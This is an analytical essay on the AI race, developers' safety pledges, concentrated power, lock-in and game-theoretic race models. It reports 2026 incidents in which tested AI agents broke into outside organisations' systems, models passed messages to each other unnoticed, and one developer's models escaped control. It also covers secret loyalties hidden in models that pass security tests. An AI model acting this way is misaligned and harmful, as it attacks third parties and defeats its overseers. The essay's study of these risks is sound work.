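In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team was to work out within four years how to control superintelligence. Both leaders left in May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That month Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the work, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more.

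A pledge like this should be good evidence, because computing power is expensive and easy to measure. But OpenAI didn't publish the figures outsiders needed to check it, and the public learned of the shortfall only because people talked to a reporter. The episode weakens OpenAI's claim to be a careful developer, but it doesn't show that other developers spend more on safety, since one that made no pledge could spend less without breaking a promise.

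Anthropic's best-known pledge, made in 2023, was to pause the training of more powerful models, or delay their release, whenever it couldn't meet its own safety requirements. On 24 February 2026 it replaced this with a more flexible policy. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that the company "didn't really feel" that unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarizes Time's report, the new policy commits Anthropic to matching or surpassing its competitors' safety efforts. Anthropic would delay development only under narrower conditions than before, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead.

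Anthropic gave two main reasons, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. One is that the total risk depends on every leading developer. If Anthropic slowed down while others didn't, less responsible companies could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The other is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit when a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

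The second reason is a real defect of rigid promises, but it is awkward for a company that asks people to trust its judgement. It implies that the cost of a safeguard might influence whether Anthropic's staff decide they need it. The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for publication and external review of risk reports, which could reduce this problem.

The first reason, competition, raises a harder question, because that is exactly when people would want such a pledge to hold. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and its *Core views* promised "externally legible commitments" to develop models beyond a certain capability only if they could meet safety standards. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the change abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead when that would be dangerous, and asks whether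 Anthropic broke promises that others had relied on. Karnofsky, who argued for the change, thinks it was a mistake to make such specific commitments. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

The new standard also fits poorly with the race to the top. A company that promises to match its competitors can lower its standards when they lower theirs, whereas the original idea was to keep higher standards and lead competitors to raise theirs. Anthropic may well do more than it has promised. But by July it had revised the new policy four more times, and outsiders can't rely much on a policy that the company can change every few weeks, even if each revision is an improvement.

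Whether dropping the pledge was right depends partly on how competitors would respond to a pause. Karnofsky told Wiblin that many people in AI either don't believe in the risks or don't mind them, and would welcome Anthropic's departure because it would improve their chances of winning. He expects that progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who shared his worries left the field. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving takes the opposite view in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Irving thinks the situation has become so dangerous that no one at a leading laboratory should be working on more capable AI, and that if one laboratory stopped, others could stop more easily. Mowshowitz was not yet convinced, but was much less sure than two weeks earlier.

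Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, blames the companies for the competition they now cite. He told Axios, as quoted by Atlas Daily, that the race might not have escalated if they "had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law". Amodei answers such criticism by saying that Anthropic has long advocated well-considered regulation, even when people accused it of trying to capture the regulators. This advocacy distinguishes Anthropic from companies that oppose new rules, though a law requiring practices it has already adopted would burden it less than its competitors.

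### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation organisation METR reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack. According to Mowshowitz, the models had for months been able to leave messages for one another during training, and OpenAI noticed only after the attack. The failure was therefore in OpenAI's supervision as well as the models' behaviour.

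At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations without authorization during tests, in incidents going back to April. In a letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote that Meta had also reported that its models escaped its control. He quoted the companies' promises to stop if they could not make their AI safe, and told them to keep those promises.

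The published accounts support Amodei's view that Anthropic's incidents were less severe than OpenAI's. But Anthropic, which presents itself as more careful, also went months before finding out what its models had done. With so few cases, the difference in severity could reflect greater care, less capable agents or luck. Comparing the number of reported incidents would be no more reliable, since some companies disclose more than others.

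Companies' reactions may be stronger evidence of which developer would be a better winner. OpenAI paused some training and withheld a model, which was costly, but it was under intense public pressure. Anthropic offered to let outsiders watch its work.

### Outside evaluators and safety ratings

In September 2026, Anthropic offered to give a team from an organisation such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. This could fix the main problem with the pledge on computing power, since an outsider could see the figures. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Altman promised to match the commitment, which would be a clear success for the race to the top if OpenAI follows through.

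In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the evaluator arrangement will work without legal force. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside some banks, but Karpf answers that banks accept those supervisors because the government requires it and can impose large fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If their salaries matched those at Anthropic, the money would probably come from people invested in the company. If they earned a fifth as much, they would eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron before Enron collapsed. He also quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

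Karpf doubts Anthropic's commitment without accusing Amodei, its chief executive, of insincerity. He is willing to treat Amodei as the least bad of the AI executives, but still expects the company to revise any proposal that gets in its way. He notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while Amodei called for a slower pace. The February policy change makes his prediction hard to dismiss. But METR published an unflattering account of the Hugging Face attack, so outside evaluators can embarrass a powerful company. Anthropic's offer would be stronger if it guaranteed evaluators several years of funding and the right to publish without permission. Amodei himself wants governments to require other companies to accept embedded evaluators, which would answer part of Karpf's objection.

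Independent ratings allow a rough comparison of companies. A panel of outside experts graded eight developers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies received grades around D. The institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, which may make its grades harsher but gives it no obvious reason to favour one company. The grades rely heavily on what companies disclose, and they predate both Anthropic's change of policy and the incidents of 2026.

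The ratings support preferring any of the three leading American companies over xAI or Meta more strongly than they support preferring Anthropic over OpenAI. But even the first comparison concerns general safety practices, such as testing and publishing policies. No company in the index scored above a D on its plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

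## Whether any winner should hold that much power

A developer's plans for controlling its AI, however good, don't settle who controls the developer. Suppose the better actor wins, whether that means the more careful company or the more democratic state, and its AI obeys it. People could still object that nobody knows how the winner will behave once nothing restrains it, that it might make a moral mistake permanent, and that it has no right to decide for everyone else. The last objection would stand even if someone could prove that the winner would rule wisely.

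### Conduct without constraints

The evidence for preferring one winner to another comes from a time when every candidate faced limits on its power. Companies have customers, competitors and employees who can resign. Governments have foreign rivals, and some also have courts and voters. An actor that behaves well under these limits may have good character or may just be responding to them, and outsiders can rarely tell which. A decisive strategic advantage would remove most of the limits, so past conduct is a poor guide to how the winner would behave afterwards.

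In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that AI companies lack "the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state". Much of what a company would have to do to build an AI autocracy would therefore be illegal, or at least very suspicious. That safeguard depends on someone being able to enforce the law against the company. He also doubts that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud, is adequate for AI companies. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that there will be too few "fingers on the button".

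Leaders also change. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days, and the United States elects a president every four years. Trusting a winner with lasting power therefore means trusting its future leaders too. If each new leader had a 5% chance of abusing that power, the chance that at least one of the next ten would abuse it would be about 40%.

The chance for each leader could be higher than 5%, because such a powerful position would attract people who want power for its own sake. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that the people most likely to become global dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. That is a reason to prefer a winner with good institutions to one with a good leader. But institutions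 restrain a leader only if other people can refuse to carry out unlawful orders.

### How a small group could seize power

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take over the government in Moscow. The coup collapsed within three days, partly because special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle and allow a very small group, or even one person, to seize power, including in an established democracy.

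"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state or military commander could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader, and so would no longer need human supporters. The head of an AI project could build a secret loyalty into its models. Military robots with such a loyalty might pass every security test and then carry out a coup after the armed forces had deployed them. Finally, insiders at an AI project or in government could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking until the insiders were strong enough to take over.

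Davidson and his co-authors propose safeguards against each of these routes. Developers should write rules that forbid their models from helping with a coup, and should give independent groups enough access to look for secret loyalties. They should also share their strongest systems with several parties, so that no small group has exclusive use of them. Governments should set rules for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

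Buying from several suppliers seems the most reliable of these measures, because a plotter would have to corrupt several companies without being caught. Audits for secret loyalties are less reliable as long as some models can recognise tests. All the safeguards have the same weakness, which is that some of the people who would have to adopt them are the people they are meant to stop. That is a reason to adopt them early, while company and government leaders still need other people's cooperation.

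A human coup could also make people more likely to lose control of AI. A commenter on the forum version of *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust the AI and can't easily have humans oversee it. Misaligned systems could then take power for themselves. If the commenter is right, the chance of losing control depends partly on how many people share control of the AI. A developer careful enough to align its early models could then still lose control after an executive removed everyone else from the process.

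### Moral mistakes that last

A winner with good intentions might still do lasting harm through lock-in, which makes one set of values or rulers very hard to change. In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve almost any set of values and to build institutions that would pursue them for "at least millions, and plausibly trillions, of years".

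MacAskill explains how this could work. A dominant power trains an AI to understand a constitution and pursue the goal of enforcing it. It puts that AI in charge of the country's military and police robots, and stores copies in several places in case an enemy destroys one. As the AI systems that enforce the constitution learn and change, the original can be reloaded to check that their goals haven't changed. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

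The comparison also shows how a winner could entrench its moral mistakes. Madison owned slaves, and the constitution he helped to write required free states to return people who had escaped from slavery. A guardian that applied the constitution exactly as its authors understood it would have enforced that clause too. Madison's generation included some of the most thoughtful political reformers of their time, so good intentions and careful thought don't prevent such mistakes. Today's winners presumably have moral blind spots too. MacAskill, a moral philosopher, told Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he has "no clue" what a good society after AGI would look like.

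A winner could reach lock-in without planning to. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can secure their position for only ten years. They use those years to secure another 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". Each step might look like a sensible precaution, since keeping power helps people protect whatever they value. A democratic government might even think it reckless not to entrench itself, because fascists could otherwise take over later.

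People living under such a mistake might not resist it. Most beings in that world would probably be AI systems, whose makers could choose their preferences, and parents might be able to choose their children's preferences. A ruler would not need to spy on subjects who could never want to rebel. Toby Ord, another philosopher, distinguishes an enforced dystopia, which a small group imposes on everyone else, from a desired one. *What is lock-in?* quotes him describing a desired dystopia as a world that people want although it "falls far short of what they could have achieved". A well-meaning winner seems more likely to produce a desired dystopia than an enforced one.

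Whether a winner should entrench its values depends on whether later generations would be more likely to correct its mistakes or to abandon what it got right. Suppose, for illustration, that a winner has a 70% chance of being right about an important moral question. If it leaves the question open, later generations have a 60% chance of correcting a wrong answer and a 10% chance of abandoning a right one. They would then have an 81% chance of ending up with the right answer, compared with 70% if the winner locked in its own. Locking it in would be better only if the chance of their abandoning a right answer were above about 26%. A winner that expects later generations to do worse should remember that it would have had little chance of correcting its own values if an earlier generation had locked in theirs. A winner that locked in its values would also face less pressure to reconsider them.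 MacAskill notes that moral progress often depends on open debate, and that a dictator need never hear an opposing view.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that anyone could impose stable values on the whole world. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he argues that only one of MacAskill's scenarios seems capable of producing this, a sudden explosion in the power of one AI, and he considers it unlikely. He adds that even a power that dominated Earth for a very long time would have to compete with alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, though that would not help people living under a bad government before then.

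MacAskill's 2025 essay partly answers Hanson by describing how lock-in could happen without a single world ruler. Individual countries could each make their own system permanent, and two countries could sign a treaty that their AI systems would enforce forever. If defending territory became much easier than attacking it, whoever held power then might keep it indefinitely. But each of these cases depends on advanced AI reliably keeping the goals people give it, and nobody has shown that it will.

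The forum post *Here Are The Pathways* traces the idea of AI lock-in to Nick Bostrom in 2005. Around that time, Bostrom wrote about a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. He thought a singleton could be good because it could prevent wars and arms races, but warned that if it went bad, no independent civilisation would be left to do better. This risk is smaller when several different societies survive, even if each makes mistakes.

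### Authority without consent

John Locke held that nobody can be subjected to another person's political power "without his own consent". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that the contemporary philosopher John Simmons uses Locke's ideas to distinguish the justification of states from the legitimacy of a particular state. In his view, having a state is justified if it is morally better than not having one, but a particular state has the right to make people obey it only if they have actually consented.

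On this view, a winner has no right to rule just because its victory would lead to a better outcome. A financial adviser who would certainly invest someone's savings better than the owner still has no right to take them. An elected American government has some claim to act for Americans, although many of them voted against it, but it has no such claim over people in Brazil or China. A company has none over anybody except, within limits, its own employees.

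Being under someone's power can be bad even when that person is kind. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, describes the Roman view that slaves lacked freedom however much latitude their masters gave them, because they could act only as long as their masters allowed it. People would be in a similar position under a winner with a decisive strategic advantage, even if it left them alone. Pettit notes that Niko Kolodny has challenged the central role of this idea of freedom. Kolodny thinks people instead resent being placed beneath someone else, as everyone except the winner would be.

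David Hume objected to Locke that almost every state began in violence, so requiring consent would make practically all governments illegitimate. Hume proposed judging governments by their benefits instead, which would favour a benevolent winner. His objection is powerful against Locke's theory, but even people who never consented to their government can usually vote, strike, emigrate or revolt. If a winner's AI made all of these useless, the winner's power would be harder to justify than an ordinary government's, whether or not anyone had consented to either.

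The best philosophical case for obeying a wise winner comes from Joseph Raz, who argues that an authority is legitimate when people act better on their own reasons by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. An aligned superintelligence might well meet this condition on many subjects, such as preventing pandemics. But where its advantage is better judgement, it could usually advise people and let them decide. Force would be necessary only where some people's choices endangered others or where everyone had to follow the same rule. This supports giving a winner authority only over particular problems, which is much less power than a decisive strategic advantage would give it.

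Other philosophers think hypothetical consent is enough. John Rawls argued that political power is legitimate when its holders follow a constitution whose essentials all citizens could endorse as reasonable people. A winner could in principle meet this standard without anyone's actual consent. But reasonable people in other countries would be very unlikely to endorse a constitution that let one company or government do whatever it liked, so the winner would have to accept limits on its power.

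### The lesser evil

The obvious reply to all these objections is that someone may get this power even if philosophers object. Amodei argues that defences against hostile AI, from drones to cyber defence, will work only if the defenders have comparably powerful AI. He wants society to empower "good" actors to keep "bad" ones in check, while holding everyone accountable. If the only alternative to an American victory is a Chinese one, refusing to choose does not protect anyone's consent. People in Brazil, for example, would be subject to one government or the other, and could reasonably prefer the one that would treat them better.

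This reply successfully defends the outcome claim, which only compares two winners. It also depends on the choice between them being unavoidable. If a lead is likely to be short, or if rivals can prevent each other from gaining a decisive advantage, a developer can't defend seeking dominance by saying that someone will dominate anyway.

Even if choosing a winner is unavoidable, that winner should hold only as much power as the emergency requires. The Roman republic could appoint a dictator in a crisis, traditionally for no more than six months. When Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC, the original justification no longer applied. Similarly, the danger of a Chinese victory might justify an American lead, but it would not justify keeping the resulting power after the danger had passed. Supporters of a particular winner should therefore say when and how it would give up its advantage.

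Having several holders of powerful AI is not necessarily safer than having one. They may cut corners to stay ahead of each other, spies have more targets, and each additional holder might misuse the technology. Someone who believes these dangers are large could accept a single winner despite the objections to concentrated power.

### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares merging Western AGI development into one project with leaving it to several. Forethought concludes that centralising is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power, but stresses that this is a very uncertain best guess.

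One argument for a single project is that Western companies would no longer have to race each other, although teams inside the project might still compete. But even with several projects, regulation could limit racing, and companies might try to outdo one another on safety. Pooling the companies' chips could also lengthen the United States' lead over China, giving it more time to pause at a dangerous moment. However, the merger might slow American progress through bureaucracy and lost innovation, or lead China to merge its own projects and perhaps blockade Taiwan. Politicians who had created the project to beat China might also find it harder to let it pause.

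The effect of centralisation on security is also unclear. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and better access to government protection. But it would also be a more valuable target, so China would try harder, and perhaps sooner, to steal its models. Forethought expects centralisation to help more against less capable thieves than against China.

The effect on power of combining AI development into one project is easier to predict. That project would have more resources than any one of several competing projects, and no rival would have the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. It would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have less access to advanced AI. It would probably also be closer to the government, since a president has limited attention to divide among projects. These changes would make a coup easier, because fewer people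 outside the project could detect secret loyalties in its AI systems or match its capabilities.

Forethought's conclusion depends partly on its view that the chance of doom from misalignment is below 10%. Someone who put it at 50% might accept much more concentrated power in return for even a modest reduction in racing. The conclusion also relies on the government being able to regulate competing companies, but American safety rules were still weak in 2026.

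Forethought thinks the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters more than the number of projects. Three companies can check one another only if they are independent and about equally capable. If one president controlled all three, they would provide little protection against that president, and a merged project with strong outside oversight could be safer.

### What could limit a winner in advance

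One proposal is for the winner to share its profits under a windfall clause, a company's promise to give away a large part of its profits if they ever become enormous. Amodei goes further in *The Adolescence of Technology*, writing that the people at the forefront of the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power". A similar promise by OpenAI is a discouraging precedent. The company capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit, but it gave up the cap when it restructured in 2025.

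Even if the company kept its promise, sharing the benefits would mainly address poverty and inequality. People who receive generous payments from a winner remain under its power if it can stop paying whenever it likes. Benefit-sharing protects them better if they own something the winner can't take back, such as voting shares or computing power in their own country. But a winner with overwhelming military power could seize those as well.

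An outside veto limits power more directly. Forethought suggests requiring companies to get a central body's approval before they train significantly more capable AI. Amodei suggests that branches of government other than the executive may need immediate oversight of the most powerful military systems. A veto works only if its holder can see what is happening and stop it. It would fail if a legislature learned about a training run after the run had finished, or if the military's AI could ignore the legislature's orders.

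Dividing control avoids relying on one overseer. Forethought describes a design in which a central project would do only the initial training and safety tests. It would have to share models close to the best available with several private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. Forethought also proposes limiting a leading company's advantage by making it sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best one. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

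That rule would limit the leader's advantage in capability rather than in time, which is useful if AI research accelerates. If progress were tenfold a year, rivals with the purchased models would be about a year behind. If it sped up to tenfold a month, they would be only a month behind, whereas without the rule the leader could use the speed-up to pull away. But every company that buys the weights is another place from which someone could steal or misuse them, so a rule meant to protect against one dominant actor would increase the danger from many smaller ones.

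The hardest problem is enforcing limits on the winner. Forethought asks what would stop a central project from ignoring its checks and balances "once it has huge amounts of power", and says it has seen no plan that seems nearly strong enough. Competition forces a company to sell its products and tolerate scrutiny, but a monopoly can choose to stop doing either. A court can't enforce a contract against someone who controls an unbeatable army. If others can still force the winner to keep its promises, the winner doesn't have a decisive strategic advantage.

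The winner's own AI could perhaps enforce the promises. MacAskill describes treaties under which both countries would align all their military and police AI with the agreed terms, so that neither government could order a violation. Each side would have to verify the other's systems, which would require understanding how models work much better than anyone does now. Such a treaty could also lock in mistakes. To reduce that danger, it could protect only the procedures for changing the rules, such as elections and term limits, and let everything else expire after a few years. Forethought's *Better Futures* proposes explicitly temporary commitments as one way to keep humanity's options open.

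Limits are therefore most useful if they take effect before anyone has won, while each contender might still lose and so has a reason to want the eventual winner restrained. Promises by companies are also most useful before then. Amodei suggests that companies publicly commit not to build or stockpile military hardware privately, not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability, and not to use their products for propaganda. A company that already dominated the world could ignore such a promise, but if outside inspectors could see a company breaking it years earlier, a government would still have time to act.

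## Whether trying to be first makes AI more dangerous

Developers and states have reasons to accept limits before anyone has won, but competition also gives them reasons to drop those limits. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause, partly because its competitors weren't slowing down. If racing often has this effect, a developer or state that tries to be first makes AI more dangerous for everyone, including itself.

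A developer racing to be first may skip tests. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a less obvious danger. If racing doubles the speed of progress, safety researchers have half as long to study and use each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. They then know less at every level of capability, even if nobody skips a test. Much safety research also measures whether a model is dangerous, which is useful only if the developer is willing to stop if it is. Some dangers call for laws or treaties, and legislatures can't speed up their deliberations to match faster AI progress.

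Some ways of speeding up AI development don't make it less safe. For example, a company whose staff work longer hours can move faster without dropping any tests. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) mentions that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin pushed its AI team to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI. Most mathematical models of AI races nevertheless assume that competitors must give up some safety to go faster, though they differ in when they predict competitors will do so.

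### How enmity lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

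Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would make the outcome worth about s − Δ to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore challenges the leader when

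s − Δ > s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s > Δ/e. To stay in front, the leader can afford a safety level of at most Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is 1 or more. This is the result that Armstrong and colleagues give.

If the lead is fixed at 0.2, the danger depends only on e, which is how much the follower minds losing. With e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. With e = 0.5, its safety is 0.4 and the chance falls to 60%. If e is 0.2 or less, the leader can take every precaution.

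Believing that a rival's victory would be terrible therefore lowers safety, whether or not the belief is true. In the worked example, a controlled American win was worth 0.9 and a controlled Chinese one 0.5, which gives an enmity of about 0.44. With a lead of 0.2, that allows a safety level of 0.45. If each side valued the other's win at only 0.1, enmity would rise to about 0.89 and safety would fall to about 0.23.

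Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams feel the same enmity, but only the follower's enmity appears in the inequality. So if the United States is ahead, how careful its developers can be depends on how much China fears an American victory. American officials increase that fear when they talk about dominating China.

In the model, a leader may also be better off losing, a possibility that Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss. With a lead of 0.1 and e = 0.5, the leader can win only by cutting its safety to 0.2, so racing is worth 0.2 to it. If it publicly committed to full safety instead, the follower could win with a safety level of almost 0.9, which the leader would value at about 0.45. But if e were 0.9, the leader would value the follower's win at only 0.09, and would prefer its own far more dangerous win, worth about 0.11.

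Nobody can measure a real laboratory's score, so these percentages aren't forecasts. The effect of enmity is more believable because enmity also has an effect in a different model. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a country that is behind doesn't use a risky technology before catching up if the competitors are only moderately hostile or if it isn't very capable. But it may do so when the competitors are highly hostile.

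### Information and the number of competitors

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams may be safer when they know less about one another. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, assuming that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2. On that scale, dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
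|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Two teams that learn they are almost tied will each give up nearly all their precautions to get ahead. If they didn't know how close they were, neither could be sure that a small cut in safety would decide the race.

This result depends on the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops that assumption and lets luck affect who wins. It calls a race decisive when a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of winning, and finds that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Information about a rival can make the race safer or more dangerous, because competitors compete less when they learn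 that they are far apart but may cut more corners when they learn that they are close. Secrecy is safer than openness only when the race is highly decisive.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that the loser's safety matters too, which makes the race more dangerous. The loser is likely to have taken fewer precautions, and each side has a reason to leave safety work to the other, just as countries have a reason to leave cutting carbon emissions to others.

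The American companies at the frontier know that they are close to one another, because they release models within days of each other and outsiders test them on the same benchmarks. Information does the most harm in this situation. But luck and differing approaches to research also affect who gets ahead, so the contest is probably less decisive than the one Armstrong and colleagues describe.

Economists have modelled competition between companies more directly. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) assume that each company divides limited resources between speed and safety, and that a catastrophe would harm every company, whoever caused it. In this model, splitting the same total resources among more companies makes each company devote a larger share of its resources to speed. Above a certain number of companies, they all keep racing even though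 the company that achieves AGI can expect to lose more than it gains from doing so.

An invented example shows why that is rational. Suppose safe AGI is worth 1 to the company that builds it, a catastrophe is worth −10 to every company, and the chance of catastrophe is 20%. Building AGI is then worth 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, so every company would prefer that nobody built it. But a company that drops out while the others continue still faces the 20% chance of catastrophe, which is worth −2. If it stays in as one of ten equal competitors, it also has a one-in-ten chance of building AGI first, so its position is worth 0.08 − 2 = −1.92. In UChicago Harris (2026), the university's account of the research, Dziuda says such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

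In this case, even a selfish company would do better to leave if its departure cut the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.8 percentage points. Karnofsky and Irving also disagree about how much leaving would reduce the danger when they discuss whether a worried company should stop.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a credible commitment to go more slowly can make competitors slow down too. In their model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can make development safer when there are few companies, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety. Restricting everyone's computing power could therefore make development less safe in a market with only a few developers. The number of companies at which this changes depends on the model's assumptions, so the result doesn't show whether three leading American companies are already too many.

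Adding competitors does not necessarily make AI development more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues find that additional teams make the outcome safer when each team knows only its own capability, and capability affects a team's chance of winning much more than skimping on safety does. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

### When speeding up is the best reply

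Abraham and colleagues at the research organisation RAND ask when a country should accelerate AGI development regardless of what its rival does. In their model, two identical countries each choose between normal and accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets a benefit A, and the second gets a smaller benefit B. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger. When both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. When only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x.

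If the rival is developing at the normal pace, accelerating increases a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x but incurs the cost c. Accelerating is therefore better when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If the rival is already accelerating, both countries incur c anyway, so accelerating is always better. When the inequality holds, accelerating is therefore the dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the other country does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries accelerate although both would prefer that neither did.

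The table shows what one country gets if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25. These invented numbers make the left side of the inequality equal to 20.

| | If c = 10 | If c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 60 | 60 |
| It alone accelerates | 70 | 50 |
| It alone holds back | 30 | 10 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

With c = 10, accelerating is always better. With c = 30, each country does best by doing what the other does, and both are better off if both hold back than if both accelerate. A country should hold back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will.

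The conclusion that a country should always match an accelerating rival depends on the assumption that a second accelerating country adds no danger, which Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation. If the second country added more than 20 to the loss in this example, a country would do better to hold back even while its rival accelerated. The model also leaves out people in other countries, so a choice that is rational for both countries could still be bad for the world.

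In a version with many rounds, Abraham and colleagues find that restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and careful development is more profitable in the meantime. Each country can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. The threat weakens as AGI approaches, because there may not be another round to carry it out.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a similar game to argue against racing. They start with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind, then change them in three steps.

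| | Both hold back | A country races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| With the dangers of racing added | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| With a decisive advantage in doubt | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| With the benefits of cooperation added | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Only the order of the numbers is meant to matter. Even with the dangers added, racing is still better for a country whatever its rival does. Cooperation changes this in the last row, where a country should hold back if it expects its rival to do the same. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt or trust dilemma.

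The dangers would have a bigger effect if Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also applied them to a country that races alone. Such a country has less reason to cut corners than one in a close contest, but it is still in a hurry. If the dangers lowered the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 2, mutual restraint would be stable even without special benefits from cooperation.

In all four rows, a country does better by racing if its rival is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't commit to that conclusion. They note that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance. If so, the payoff when both race could fall below zero, and a country would then do better to hold back even if its rival is certain to race.

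### A race that could defeat its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also show why the race is a bad idea. Supporters of the race assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to protect themselves.

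If advanced AI would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, a rational rival would regard an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack to stop it. The rapid progress needed for such an advantage would also make losing control of the AI more likely, and an AI that could defeat a superpower's army would be just as dangerous to the country that built it. Even if American leaders kept control, the power they gained at home could destroy the democracy that the project was supposed to defend.

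Katzke and Futerman treat these as three barriers that a country has to get past to win. If it had an 80% chance of getting past each one, its chance of getting past all three would be only about 51%.

Their argument is strongest against people who expect the leader in AI to gain total dominance. Someone who expects the leader to gain only better cyber defences or a richer economy doesn't accept the assumption of a decisive advantage, and on that view both the prize and the danger are smaller. Katzke and Futerman agree that the United States can try to keep a general technological lead over China without racing to superintelligence.

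### Preventive attack

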